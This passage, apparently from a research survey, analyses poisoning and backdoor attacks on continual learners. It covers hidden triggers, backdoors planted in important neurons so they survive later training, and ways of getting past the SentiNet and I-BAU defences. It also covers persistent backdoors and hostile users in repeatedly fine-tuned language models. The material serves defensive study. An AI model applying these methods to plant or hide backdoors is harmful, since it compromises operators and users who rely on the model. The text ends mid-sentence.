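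Li and Ditzler published a forgetting attack the year before Kang and colleagues published theirs, as did Han and colleagues. Kang and colleagues nonetheless describe their attack as the first to promote catastrophic forgetting in continual learning. Its new feature is a delayed effect, which they achieve by poisoning what the generator learns.

### Wrong answers that need a trigger

The 2020 attack by Umer and colleagues uses a grey square, 3 by 3 pixels, in the lower right corner of an image as its trigger. The attacker adds the square to 1% of the training images of one or more later tasks and labels those images wrongly. The first task's data stays clean, but the false rule carries over to that task, so the trained model tends to misclassify first-task images that contain the square. The attack does not affect accuracy on images without the square.

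The experiments used EWC in the task-incremental scenario, with five tasks. Umer and colleagues report accuracy on mixed test sets in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the first task's images contain the square. The table gives the percentage accuracy on images with the square, inferred from the results for the 50% mixture.

| Tasks poisoned | Permuted digits, no trigger | Permuted digits, trigger | Digit pairs, no trigger | Digit pairs, trigger |
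|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8 | – | 98.1 | – |
| Last task only | 98.1 | 85 | 96.4 | 54 |
| Last two tasks | 98.0 | 83 | 98.3 | 54 |
| All but the first | 98.0 | 39 | 98.6 | 54 |

On permuted digits, poisoning only the last task had little effect, and the network still correctly classified 85% of the images with the square. The attack became strong only when every later task contained poison. On digit pairs, the attack brought accuracy close to the 50% expected from random guessing, no matter how many tasks were poisoned.

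Umer and colleagues write that the attacker can control how much the model forgets. In their experiments, the attacker does this only by choosing how many test images carry the square, because the model stays the same. They also write that the model will not forget the false rule over time. The experiments don't test this, because every attack poisoned the last task, so the model never trained on a clean task afterward.

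### A trigger too faint to see

*Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) explains that replay gives some protection against such an attack. If the attacker poisons only images of the new task, the replayed images continue to train the classifier on the old task. An attacker who knows about the replay can counter this by taking images from the old task, adding the trigger and a false label, and hiding them among the new task's data. Like label flipping, this requires some examples of the old task.

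They also replaced the visible square with a faint frame around the digit. The frame raises the brightness of its pixels from 0 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change too small for a person to see. A network can still use it easily because the change is repeated over hundreds of pixels. In the later version of the attack, the frame is five pixels wide and covers 460 of the image's 784 pixels, and most of the pixels it covers are otherwise black in every image.

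*False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) presents that version, which poisons 1% of the data in the last task only and adds colour photographs. The table gives percentage accuracy on the first task. Under attack, every test image carries the trigger except those of class 0, the false label.

| Tasks and scenario | Method | No attack | Attack, with trigger |
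|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, domain-incremental | EWC | 88 | 10 |
| Rotated digits, domain-incremental | Synaptic Intelligence | 88 | 14 |
| Rotated digits, domain-incremental | Generative replay | 95 | 11 |
| Digit pairs, domain-incremental | Generative replay | 96 | 46 |
| House-number pairs, domain-incremental | Generative replay | 63 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 pairs, domain-incremental | Generative replay | 81 | 40 |
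| Rotated digits, class-incremental | Generative replay | 73 | 8 |
| Digit pairs, class-incremental | Generative replay | 84 | 43 |

An online variant of EWC did about as badly as EWC. So did a version of generative replay that trains on the old network's probabilities for each replayed image instead of a single label.

The lowest possible accuracy depends on how many test images belong to class 0. A completely successful attack leaves accuracy at about 10% with ten classes and about 50% with two, so the 46% on digit pairs is close to total success. On the two sets of colour images, the attack changed the answer for 98% to 100% of the images with the trigger. Accuracy on the other four tasks, measured without the trigger, mostly changed by no more than a few points.

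In contrast to the 2020 experiments, Umer and Polikar do not report the attacked model's accuracy on first-task images without the trigger, except those of class 0. The table shows only that the trigger works, although they describe the result as forgetting. Ordinary accuracy on the first task probably held up, as it did in 2020 and on the other tasks here, but the experiments do not confirm this.

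False memories also affect other methods. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023) describes tests on 11 continual learners in all three scenarios, with an attacker who doesn't know the details of the model. It reports that poisoning at any stage could damage any earlier or later task.

### Backdoors that survive later training

A backdoor is more useful to an attacker if it still works after the model has learned more tasks from clean data. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) first tested three existing backdoors by planting them in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. On an example image of a dog, all three stopped working after a few more tasks. The part of the image that most influenced the network's answer had moved from the trigger to the dog's face.

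The three ordinary backdoors still had average success rates of 73% to 75% over the five tasks when the learner used Learning without Forgetting (LwF), so the paper's claim that ordinary backdoors don't persist is too strong. The paper's own two attacks averaged 90% and 92%.

In the blind task backdoor, the attacker alters the code that computes the training loss, for instance in a public software repository. The attacker never sees the data or the trained model. During training, the altered code adds the trigger to a small share of the images, gives them the attacker's label, and minimises

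$$L(x, y) \;+\; \lambda\, L(x^+, y^+) .$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are clean images and labels, $x^+$ and $y^+$ are images with the trigger and their false labels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the backdoor. A constraint keeps the loss on each earlier task from rising by more than about 5%. The operator uses the same code for every task, so later training keeps reinforcing the backdoor, which helps explain why it survives.

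In the latent task backdoor, the attacker controls the training of only one task, and all the others are clean. The attack relies on the observation that the weights of neurons important for one task change little as the network learns later tasks. Guo and colleagues compared 200 neurons that were important for the first task with 200 random ones in a network that learned five CIFAR-10 tasks. By the end of training, the weights of the important neurons had changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for the random ones. Different tasks mostly used different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two tasks.

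The attacker therefore puts the backdoor where later tasks are unlikely to disturb it. The attacker ranks the neurons by the same measure of importance that EWC uses, selects most of the top 2%, adds a small value to their weights, and trains the network on images with the trigger by minimising

$$L(x^+, y^+) \;+\; \max\big(0,\; L(x,y) - \varepsilon\big) .$$

The second term penalizes the loss on clean images only when it exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, so training concentrates on the backdoor until clean accuracy starts to drop.

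Guo and colleagues tested this idea directly by comparing backdoors in important neurons with backdoors in random ones over 20 runs. The loss on images with the trigger stayed low through all five tasks when the backdoor was in important neurons, but rose sharply as soon as the second task began when it was in random ones. The choice of neurons therefore matters a great deal, at least for the replay method tested.

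The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pairs with the backdoor in the first task. Success is the percentage of triggered images that the model classifies with the attacker's label, and accuracy is measured on clean images. XdG switches on a different subset of units for each task, and A-GEM uses stored examples to block harmful updates.

| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Latent: success | Latent: accuracy | Blind: success | Blind: accuracy |
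|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 81 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| EWC | 86 | 90 | 82 | 95 | 82 |
| XdG | 86 | 82 | 78 | 89 | 81 |
| LwF | 88 | 90 | 83 | 95 | 84 |
| Generative replay | 64 | 89 | 63 | 94 | 59 |
| A-GEM | 91 | 93 | 88 | 92 | 88 |

The latent attack succeeded on 82% to 95% of triggered images across two network types and three datasets. It was least successful with XdG on CIFAR-10, where it also lowered clean accuracy by 8 points, enough for an attentive operator to notice.

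The backdoor fades slowly. On the ten tasks of permuted digits with EWC, the attack's success rate ranged from 81% to 97%, depending on when the attack began and how many tasks followed, and fell by less than 1.4 points per task. The latent attack also worked on a text classifier that learned ten pairs of newsgroup topics. The trigger was the name of a baseball player, Ray Lankford, at the end of a post about ice hockey, and it made the model classify the post as baseball. The success rate averaged 93.4% and was still 85% after the last task. When the trigger was a real orange ball in photographs, the success rate was 86% with LwF and 82% with generative replay.

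Both attacks need more than poisoned data, because someone who only supplies a dataset can't change the loss function or choose which neurons carry the backdoor. The outside contractor whom Kluss and Bunzel describe could carry out the latent attack, as could someone who publishes pretrained weights that others train further.

### SentiNet and I-BAU

Guo and colleagues tested the latent attack against two defences, using LwF on CIFAR-10. SentiNet finds the region of an image that most influenced the model's answer and pastes it onto other images. If the model gives them all the same label, the region probably contains a trigger. I-BAU repeatedly searches for the small change to the inputs that does the most harm, then retrains the model to resist it.

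| | Backdoor success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90 | 83 |
| SentiNet | 89.5 | 81 |
| I-BAU | 88 | 79 |

Neither SentiNet nor I-BAU was very effective, but the attacker had prepared for both. To evade SentiNet, the attacker added a loss term that makes the influential region of an image with the trigger resemble that of a clean image. To evade I-BAU, the attacker used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a trigger from the model, then trained the model to answer correctly when that reconstruction was present. I-BAU's search then presumably finds a harmless pattern instead of the real trigger.

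The paper gives no results for the unmodified attack. SentiNet might well catch it, because in the example images the network's attention stayed on the trigger through all five tasks, which is the sign SentiNet looks for. The results show that an attacker who knows which defence the operator uses can get past it. They give little evidence about an attacker who doesn't know, or about the other five continual learning methods.

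### When better retention preserves the backdoor

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, studied models that operators keep updating as their data changes. They found, in theory and in experiments, that ordinary fine-tuning on fresh data gradually erases a backdoor, and that well-chosen learning rates speed this up. Umer and colleagues noticed that continual learning methods protect false rules along with true ones. If so, these methods work against the erasure.

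The earlier two-weight example illustrates this if we add a third weight that responds only to a trigger. The old task has a clean input (1, 0, 0) with target 1, and the attacker adds a triggered input (1, 0, 1) with target −1. The model fits both with the weights (1, 0, −2). It then learns the honest task at 45°, whose input has no trigger.

| | Weights afterwards | Clean old input | Old input with trigger |
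|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | (1, 0, −2) | 1 | −1 |
| No protection | (2, 1, −2) | 2 | 0 |
| EWC | (1, 2, −2) | 1 | −1 |

Without protection against forgetting, training on the new task degrades the correct answer and the attacker's answer by the same amount. EWC preserves both exactly. The output for a triggered input is the ordinary output plus a fixed shift of −2, so anything that preserves the ordinary output also preserves the attacker's answer. Replaying clean old examples would have the same effect, because none of them contains the trigger, so none contradicts the false rule.

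*BadGCL* (2026), a paper on continual learning from graph data, makes a more general version of this argument. It derives an upper bound on the loss on triggered inputs. The bound consists of the loss on clean first-task data, which the learner tries to keep low, and several other terms, which the attacker tries to make small in advance. If the attacker succeeds, updates that preserve the clean first task must also preserve the backdoor. The argument doesn't cover backdoors for which those other terms stay large.

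*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found in experiments that methods for reducing forgetting made a backdoor more persistent, as long as they preserved performance on the task the attacker had targeted. The attacker in that study acts only before the model is released and has no influence on later fine-tuning.

Stored replay can reinforce a backdoor more directly if poisoned examples end up in the memory buffer, because the model trains on the false rule again at every later stage. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) argues that this is worse in contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related inputs close together in its feature space. Each replayed example with the trigger then distorts the features that later tasks build on.

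In generative replay, a generator that reproduces the trigger passes the backdoor on to the next classifier. If the generator loses the trigger, as in the attack of Kang and colleagues, this removes the backdoor but causes the classifier to misclassify ordinary images.

However, a backdoor can survive even when a learner retains little. On permuted digits, Guo and colleagues' generative replay learner forgot most of what it had learned, averaging 22% to 37% accuracy even without an attack, yet the latent backdoor still succeeded 91% of the time. The attack also wasn't clearly weaker against replay-based methods, which let the parameters change more than regularisation-based methods do. On ResNet-18, its success rate averaged 89.4% against replay and 90.8% against regularisation, although the attacker used more neurons against replay, which may have offset the larger parameter changes.

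In the three-weight example, forgetting never removes the backdoor's own weight of −2, because inputs without the trigger have a zero in the third position and so contribute no gradient to that weight. Weight decay would shrink it slowly, as it would the weight on any other unused signal. Deep networks share features between clean inputs and inputs with the trigger, which is probably why ordinary backdoors fade in practice. Because of this sharing, updates large enough to remove a backdoor quickly can also damage old tasks whose data the operator no longer has.

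## Poisoned tasks that also damage later learning

An attack on plasticity harms tasks that the model hasn't trained on yet. The data for those tasks is clean, but the model learns them less well because it trained on the attacker's data earlier. Kluss and Bunzel give the example of a system that has to learn to detect each new type of cancer as researchers discover it. Someone who manipulates the data for one update could keep the system from learning the next type.

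Suppose an attacker poisons the second of three tasks. A comparison with a clean run can reveal three kinds of damage:

| | Clean run | Poisoned run | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, at the end | 70% | 55% | forgetting |
| Task 2, right after training on it | 90% | 60% | harm to the poisoned task itself |
| Task 3, right after training on it | 92% | 77% | lost plasticity |

The harm to task 2 is the least surprising, since a model that trains on bad examples of a class usually recognises that class badly, in ordinary training too. If $p$ is the poisoned task, the plasticity lost on a later task $j$ is

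$$R^{\text{clean}}_{j,j} - R^{\text{poisoned}}_{j,j}, \qquad j > p .$$

BWT doesn't capture this loss, because it only measures how accuracy on a task changes after the model has learned it. Final accuracy does capture the loss, but it also falls if the model learns a later task properly and then forgets it, or if it confuses the new classes with old ones.

### Losing plasticity on clean data

Networks can lose plasticity without an attacker. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) showed severe losses over thousands of clean tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), a network that loses plasticity may either become unable to fit new training data or fit the data but do badly on new inputs. Without a clean rerun for comparison, a drop in accuracy on later tasks therefore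 does not prove an attack.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) questions whether the abrupt task changes in most experiments reflect real continual learning, and finds that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually. The attack experiments below all switch abruptly between tasks, so they may overstate what an attacker could do to a system whose data changes slowly.

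One proposed cause of the loss, from *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), is that training on a task keeps renewing the directions in the network that the task uses, while the others gradually weaken. On this account, if the training data is narrow, a few directions dominate and squeeze out those that new tasks need. An attacker could try to exploit this with a task that the network can solve using one simple feature.

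Training on blurred images can also impair later learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes a 2017 experiment in which a network trained first on blurred CIFAR images was then significantly worse at learning from the original images.

### One blurred task

Pawlak and colleagues built an attack from image corruptions in a standard robustness benchmark, such as blur, noise and low contrast. They applied these to the images of one task and left the labels correct. The attack needs no optimisation, so it suits an attacker who has only one task's data and never sees the model.

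They compared two main designs. In the first, the attacker applies the same corruption to every class in the task. In the second, the attacker corrupts only half of the classes, which creates a false cue. If the task contains two classes and all the images of one are blurred, the network can tell the classes apart by blur alone, without learning what the objects look like.

The experiments used the class-incremental scenario, with methods that store no old examples. The researchers split CIFAR-10 into five pairs of classes and poisoned the third. CIFAR-100 had a first task of 50 classes and five more of ten, and Tiny ImageNet had a first task of 100 and five more of 20. On both of these, they poisoned the fourth task. The table gives final accuracy with clean data, in per cent, and the change under each attack, in points. All results are averages over five runs with Gaussian blur. (The changes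 of −13.3 and +1.2 follow from the published averages over all tasks.)

| Dataset and method | Clean: earlier tasks | Clean: later tasks | All classes blurred: earlier | All classes blurred: later | False cue: earlier | False cue: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, joint training | 93.4 | 92.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LwF | 62.3 | 63.9 | −3.2 | +1.5 | −18.5 | −13.7 |
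| CIFAR-10, EWC | 11.6 | 24.0 | +3.4 | +5.5 | −7.9 | +0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, LwF | 30.6 | 69.7 | −13.3 | −1.1 | −7.1 | −7.4 |
| CIFAR-100, EWC | 17.8 | 57.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, LwF | 23.0 | 65.9 | −10.5 | −7.3 | −5.5 | −3.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the false cue made LwF lose 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones, while joint training on the same data lost nothing on either. In joint training, the sharp images of the eight other classes contradict the cue, but nothing contradicts it when the tasks are learned in sequence.

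In joint training, the damage stays within the poisoned classes but is more severe there than with LwF. When both classes in the pair were blurred, joint training's accuracy on them fell from 93.6% to 0.1%, presumably because the network learned that only blurred images belong to those classes and the test images are sharp. With LwF, it fell only from 50.2% to 39.9%. Blurring both classes lowered average accuracy over all five tasks by 18.2 points in joint training and 2.7 points with LwF, while the false cue lowered it by 9.3 points in joint training and 14.5 points with LwF. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning is more severe in continual learning than in joint training, which is true for the tasks the attacker didn't poison but not always for the average over all five tasks.

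Pawlak and colleagues also conclude that the false cue harms later tasks more than uniform corruption does. Their CIFAR results support this, and LwM, a method related to LwF, gave almost the same figures. On Tiny ImageNet, though, uniform blur did more harm to both earlier and later tasks. They attribute this to the dataset's larger number of classes.

The EWC results give little support to the claim about later learning. In the table's four EWC comparisons for later tasks, accuracy never fell by more than half a point. On CIFAR-10, EWC averaged only 18.2% over all tasks on clean data, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. The gains under uniform blur probably arise because the model chooses the two poisoned classes less often and so makes fewer mistakes on the others. EWC's accuracy on the poisoned pair fell from 20.0% to 4.2%.

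The measured damage also depends on when accuracy is tested. On CIFAR-100 with EWC, one attack lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by 12.6 points right after the poisoned task, but by the end of the sequence no attack had a clear effect on those tasks. Clean training on later tasks had erased much of the same knowledge anyway.

### Lost plasticity or misplaced answers

The lower accuracy on later tasks doesn't necessarily mean the network became worse at learning. Pawlak and colleagues report final accuracy for these tasks, which also depends on how the model chooses between old and new classes. On CIFAR-10, after a false-cue attack, the finished model almost never chose the blurred class and chose its sharp partner far too often. It may therefore have assigned some images from later tasks to the sharp class even though it had learned useful features for them.

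LwF may have helped spread this error, because it preserves the old network's outputs on the new images. After the attack, the old network probably treats any sharp image as evidence for the sharp class. The new images are all sharp, so LwF would preserve the mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, because stronger regularisation reduced the harm to later tasks.

Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the false cue interferes with learning the later tasks. When they projected the model's outputs onto a two-dimensional map, they found that the poisoned task had shifted some class boundaries without collapsing the classes into a single cluster, and that the errors carried over into later tasks. This result is compatible with either explanation. Measuring accuracy right after each later task would help to distinguish between the two, as would a linear probe trained on clean examples of all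 the classes.

### How much the attacker has to corrupt

The attacker has to corrupt nearly every image of the affected classes. On CIFAR-100, corrupting 80% of the images in half of the poisoned task's classes did much less harm than corrupting all the images in those classes. Milder corruptions also lowered accuracy when they covered at least 90% of the images, but at lower shares even the strongest had a negligible effect. A few sharp images of a "blurred" class are probably enough to keep the network from relying on blur to identify that class.

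The strength of the corruption matters less, but the weakest setting had only a slight effect, and only on the poisoned task. Mixing five corruptions across the classes also often weakened the attack, but sometimes strengthened it. On CIFAR-100 with LwF, mixed corruption of every class reduced performance on later tasks by 3.6 points, compared with 1.1 for blur alone. On Tiny ImageNet, the mixed false cue reduced it by 6.7 points and the single cue by 3.9. The tables don't include error ranges, so it is hard to tell whether these differences are real.

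These requirements make the attack easy to see for a person who looks at the images, but an operator who only monitors accuracy could miss it. When Pawlak and colleagues took the validation images from the poisoned task, accuracy looked reasonable, but accuracy on clean test images was much lower. The false cue was also harder for their detector to catch than uniform corruption. However, the harm to other tasks disappeared when the learner could replay a buffer of clean examples.

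### Learning blockers

In a paper from August 2026, Kluss and Bunzel aimed to stop a model from learning one particular later task. Pawlak and colleagues also claim to be the first to study poisoning attacks on plasticity. They presented their paper at a conference in August 2025, although the proceedings are dated 2026.

In Kluss and Bunzel's experiments, each task contains a single class of MNIST or CIFAR-10, so the model learns ten classes one at a time. The "victim" is the task the attacker wants the model to fail on. In the table, other tasks may come between the "task before the victim" and the victim.

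| Attack | Whose data changes | How it changes | Needs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Exchange | a task before the victim | all its images get the victim's label | no |
| Full-Tensor-Exchange | a task before the victim | the victim's images replace its own, under its own label | no |
| Attraction-Coincident | the victim | noise pulls its images towards an earlier class | yes |
| Repulsion-Coincident | the victim | noise pushes its images away from an earlier class | yes |
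| Attraction-Preceding | the task before the victim | noise pulls its images towards the victim's class | yes |
| Repulsion-Preceding | the task before the victim | noise pushes its images away from the victim's class | yes |

Kluss and Bunzel define a learning blocker broadly to include data that stops the model from learning the altered task itself. The two coincident attacks don't qualify under the narrower definition of plasticity above, because the later task is no longer clean.

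They tested three methods. iCaRL stores examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose stored examples have the closest average features. ER-ACE replays stored examples but computes separate losses for stored and new data, so that the newest class doesn't crowd out the old ones. DER, here short for dynamically expandable representation, adds a new feature extractor for each task and freezes the old ones. Another method, dark experience replay, is also called DER. ContinualAI's *Releases*, the release notes for the software library they used, list a new "DER strategy" without spelling out the name. If the experiments used that strategy, the DER results might be for dark experience replay instead.

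The paper gives a total of 4,480 runs, but its own counts add up to 4,500. Half of these are comparison runs without an attack. Each attack on each combination of tasks ran ten times, always with the classes in the same order.

#### Exchanged labels and images

Label-Exchange had the clearest effect. On MNIST with iCaRL, it lowered accuracy on the victim task for all 36 task pairs, by up to 62 points. On CIFAR-10, where the victim always came directly after the poisoned task, the largest drop was about 40 points, with DER. ER-ACE and iCaRL also lost a lot of accuracy on all but one class.

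If every 2 in the data carries the label 9, the model first learns that 2s are 9s and then has to learn real 9s under the same label. Storing examples makes this worse, because the mislabelled 2s can enter the buffer. With iCaRL, the average for the label 9 would then lie between the two digits. This may be why replay failed to protect the later task here, although it protected other tasks in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, where the buffer was clean.

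However, the attack replaces a whole task, so an operator would have many chances to notice it. The expected label is missing, a label from a future task appears too early, and the model never learns the poisoned class. Kluss and Bunzel also needed several attempts to get around the library's automatic sorting and checks.

Full-Tensor-Exchange had a weaker effect on later learning in CIFAR-10. ER-ACE and iCaRL lost accuracy on some victim tasks, while DER did better on the first victim task than it did without the attack and about the same on the rest. Forgetting of the poisoned class rose by up to about 25 points across the three methods, which Kluss and Bunzel count as damage to stability. But the poisoned task contained no real images of its own class, so the models mostly forgot a false association, or a habit of choosing the newest label, rather than knowledge of that class.

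#### Noise in the victim's own data

The other four attacks use projected gradient descent, a common way to make adversarial examples. The attacker trains a copy of the model, picks a label $y$, and changes each image in small steps:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\!\left(x_n - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla J(x_n, y)}{\lVert \nabla J(x_n, y)\rVert_2}\right).$$

Here $J$ is the loss for the label $y$, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and Proj keeps the image within a fixed distance of the original. In the published formulas, both kinds of attack take the same steps towards $y$, but the Attraction attacks keep the version of the image with the lowest loss and the Repulsion attacks keep the one with the highest. The Repulsion attacks may therefore not push the images away from the label, unless the code differs from the formulas.

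The coincident attacks reduced accuracy on the victim task to near zero for all three methods, with one exception under Repulsion. Without an attack, DER scored above 80% on the same tasks. The effect is large, but the damage is to the poisoned task itself, much as with "unlearnable examples", one of the attacks that Abbasi and colleagues used for comparison. Kluss and Bunzel argue that Repulsion works by triggering the learner's own protection against forgetting. They could have tested this by training an unprotected model on the same noisy data, but report no such comparison.

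The size of the effect is also puzzling. On average, the attacker altered fewer than half of the 5,000 images in a class, so more than 2,500 were still clean. With Pawlak and colleagues' corruptions, leaving a fifth of the images clean removed most of the harm.

Kluss and Bunzel describe the noise as hard for a person to see. Their distance limit of 6 permits an average change of about 0.11 in each of an image's 3,072 colour values, if those values run from 0 to 1. That is close to BrainWash's smaller bound, and nobody has tested whether people would notice it.

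#### Noise in the task before the victim

The preceding attacks test the central claim most directly, because the victim's data stays clean and the attacker adds only noise to the task before it. They also demand the most knowledge, since the attacker has to train a copy of the model on both tasks. The results on the eight victim tasks were mixed:

| Method | Attraction-Preceding: victim's accuracy | Repulsion-Preceding: victim's accuracy |
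|---|---|---|
| DER | about the same as without an attack | lower on 4 of 8, much higher on one |
| ER-ACE | slightly lower on 5 of 8, over 20 points higher on one | mostly unchanged, much higher on one |
| iCaRL | higher on 5 of 8, lower on 3 | clearly higher on two, clearly lower on one |

If the noise had no consistent effect and each victim was equally likely to go up or down, at least five of eight would go down 36% of the time. The small losses with ER-ACE are therefore weak evidence. Under Repulsion-Preceding, the same victim had the large gain with both DER and ER-ACE, which suggests that the outcome depends on the particular pair of classes. Because the order of the classes never changed, the experiments can't separate the effect of a class from the effect of its place in the sequence.

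Kluss and Bunzel report that Repulsion-Preceding can reduce plasticity by up to 10 points, depending on the task, and accuracy on the poisoned class by up to 70 points. Average forgetting was negative, which they interpret as a sign that the attack can reduce forgetting. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned the poisoned class so badly that its accuracy on that class had little room to fall. Their summary table nevertheless lists the attack as harming both stability and plasticity.

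### The position of the poisoned task

A poisoned task that comes early in the sequence can harm more of the tasks still to be learned, but fewer old ones. The BrainWash attack did more total damage to old tasks when it came later.

Pawlak and colleagues trained with LwF and planted the false cue in each of the five CIFAR-10 tasks in turn. Poisoning the first task harmed later training by far the most. The network has random weights at that point, and if it can solve the task by telling blurred images from sharp ones, it can do so without learning features that later tasks could use. The blurred images also came first in the 2017 experiment. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* describes a similar effect in reinforcement learning, called primacy bias, in which early learning can harm later learning.

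Kluss and Bunzel found the same tendency with Full-Tensor-Exchange on MNIST. The largest drop, about 60 points, came when the poisoned task was first and the victim task was last. The attack was least effective when the two were close together. Label-Exchange showed no such pattern, so an early position doesn't strengthen every attack.

Pawlak and colleagues consider the risk to the first task less important in practice, because the operator has more control over that task than over later ones. That is reasonable if the operator collects the first dataset and trains the initial model in-house, but an operator who starts from someone else's pretrained network has much less control over that stage. In the setting Pawlak and colleagues describe, though, the hostile supplier can't target the first task, because it doesn't know when the operator will use its data.

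## Forgetting in language models that are fine-tuned repeatedly

Developers of language models usually start with a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. A company may do this many times, for instance once for each new product or batch of user feedback. Each round of fine-tuning is a task in the sense used so far.

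A language model's earlier tasks are harder to define than an image classifier's. A classifier that has learned five pairs of digits has a test set for each pair. The capabilities a language model might forget include general skills such as arithmetic, factual knowledge, instruction following, and its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Many of these emerge together in pretraining, so researchers often have no score from right after the model learned a task to compare with. Instead, they run standard benchmarks before and after fine-tuning and report the drop, which can miss the loss of capabilities that the benchmarks don't cover.

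### Who supplies the data

Customers of a fine-tuning service control an entire task because they upload the whole dataset, but the harm usually stays in their own copy of the model. Users whose conversations or ratings are used for training control only part of a task, but the result affects everyone who uses the model. People who publish text on the web control a tiny share of a very large dataset and can't be sure whether or when a developer will train on their text.

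*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with very few steps between a user's messages and the model's weights. An application sends its chat messages to a server running Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The server stores each conversation with a score from an automatic checker. Once enough conversations have accumulated, a second process draws random batches from the store, updates the model and loads the new weights into the running server. A conversation stays in the store for up to 25 or 50 updates, depending on the training method, so it can influence the weights more than once.

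In the experiment, another model played hostile users who tried to talk Qwen3-8B into breaking its operator's rules. Without training, Qwen3-8B followed the rules 27% of the time. After training on 100 scenarios in five groups, the best version followed them 75% of the time, and its scores on earlier groups had fallen 4 points from its best on each. With two other training methods, scores fell 5 and 8 points.

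The hostile users failed to damage the model because they didn't control the checker that scored its answers. If the system had learned from users' ratings instead, the hostile users would have supplied both the conversations and the scores.

### What a sequence costs

Developers fine-tune language models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the dataset contains an answer to each prompt, and training teaches the model to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

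*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by training Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images and text, on five tasks in turn, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. It used datasets released in 2025 because the model may have seen older ones during pretraining, which would make forgetting look milder than it is.

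The table gives average accuracy in per cent, and BWT is calculated from the published averages. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO are variants of RL. The last column covers 11 benchmarks not used in training.

| Method | Right after each task | End of sequence | BWT | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 35 | – | 59.5 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 | 53.1 |
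| GRPO with a penalty on drift | 58.7 | 52.2 | −8.2 | – |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.3 | 44.7 | −13.2 | 51.8 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 | 50.9 |

After five rounds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model scored only about 5 points higher on the five tasks than it had before the first round. It scored 52.1% on the medical questions, down from 57.4% at the start. Its score on one chart-reading test outside the five tasks fell from 71.6% to 40.6%, although one of the tasks consisted of questions about financial charts.

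Other task sequences cause much less forgetting. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on six text tasks, from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines. (The adversarial perturbations in the title are a training aid, not an attack.) BWT was −2.1 without protection, −2.1 with EWC and −0.1 with replay. The unprotected model's final average was 55.2, higher than the 52.9 of a model trained on all six tasks together. Each test set had only 200 examples, so the standard error of a single accuracy figure can be as high as 3.5 points, and the ranking of the methods may be due to chance.

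The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between 28 and 2 points to a single cause. Liu and colleagues used 2,000 training examples per task and updated a small set of added weights, while Luo and colleagues updated all of their SFT model's weights, using up to 8,000 examples. The two studies also used different tasks and models.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

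RL forgot less than SFT in that sequence, but it still forgot a lot. It had done better in experiments with a single new task. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained models to follow precise instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and then measured the average drop on the other two tasks, a mathematics benchmark, and two safety tests. All figures in the table are percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement. The RL method is GRPO.

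| Model and new task | SFT: gain on new task | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on new task | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
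| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The SFT models learned from answers written by a larger model. Part of their forgetting may come from the high learning rate. In a related test, where the model trained on correct answers it had written before fine-tuning, a learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model no longer reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs.

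Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern when they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They propose that forgetting depends on how much training changes the model's answers to the new task's prompts, whichever method causes the change. They measure this with

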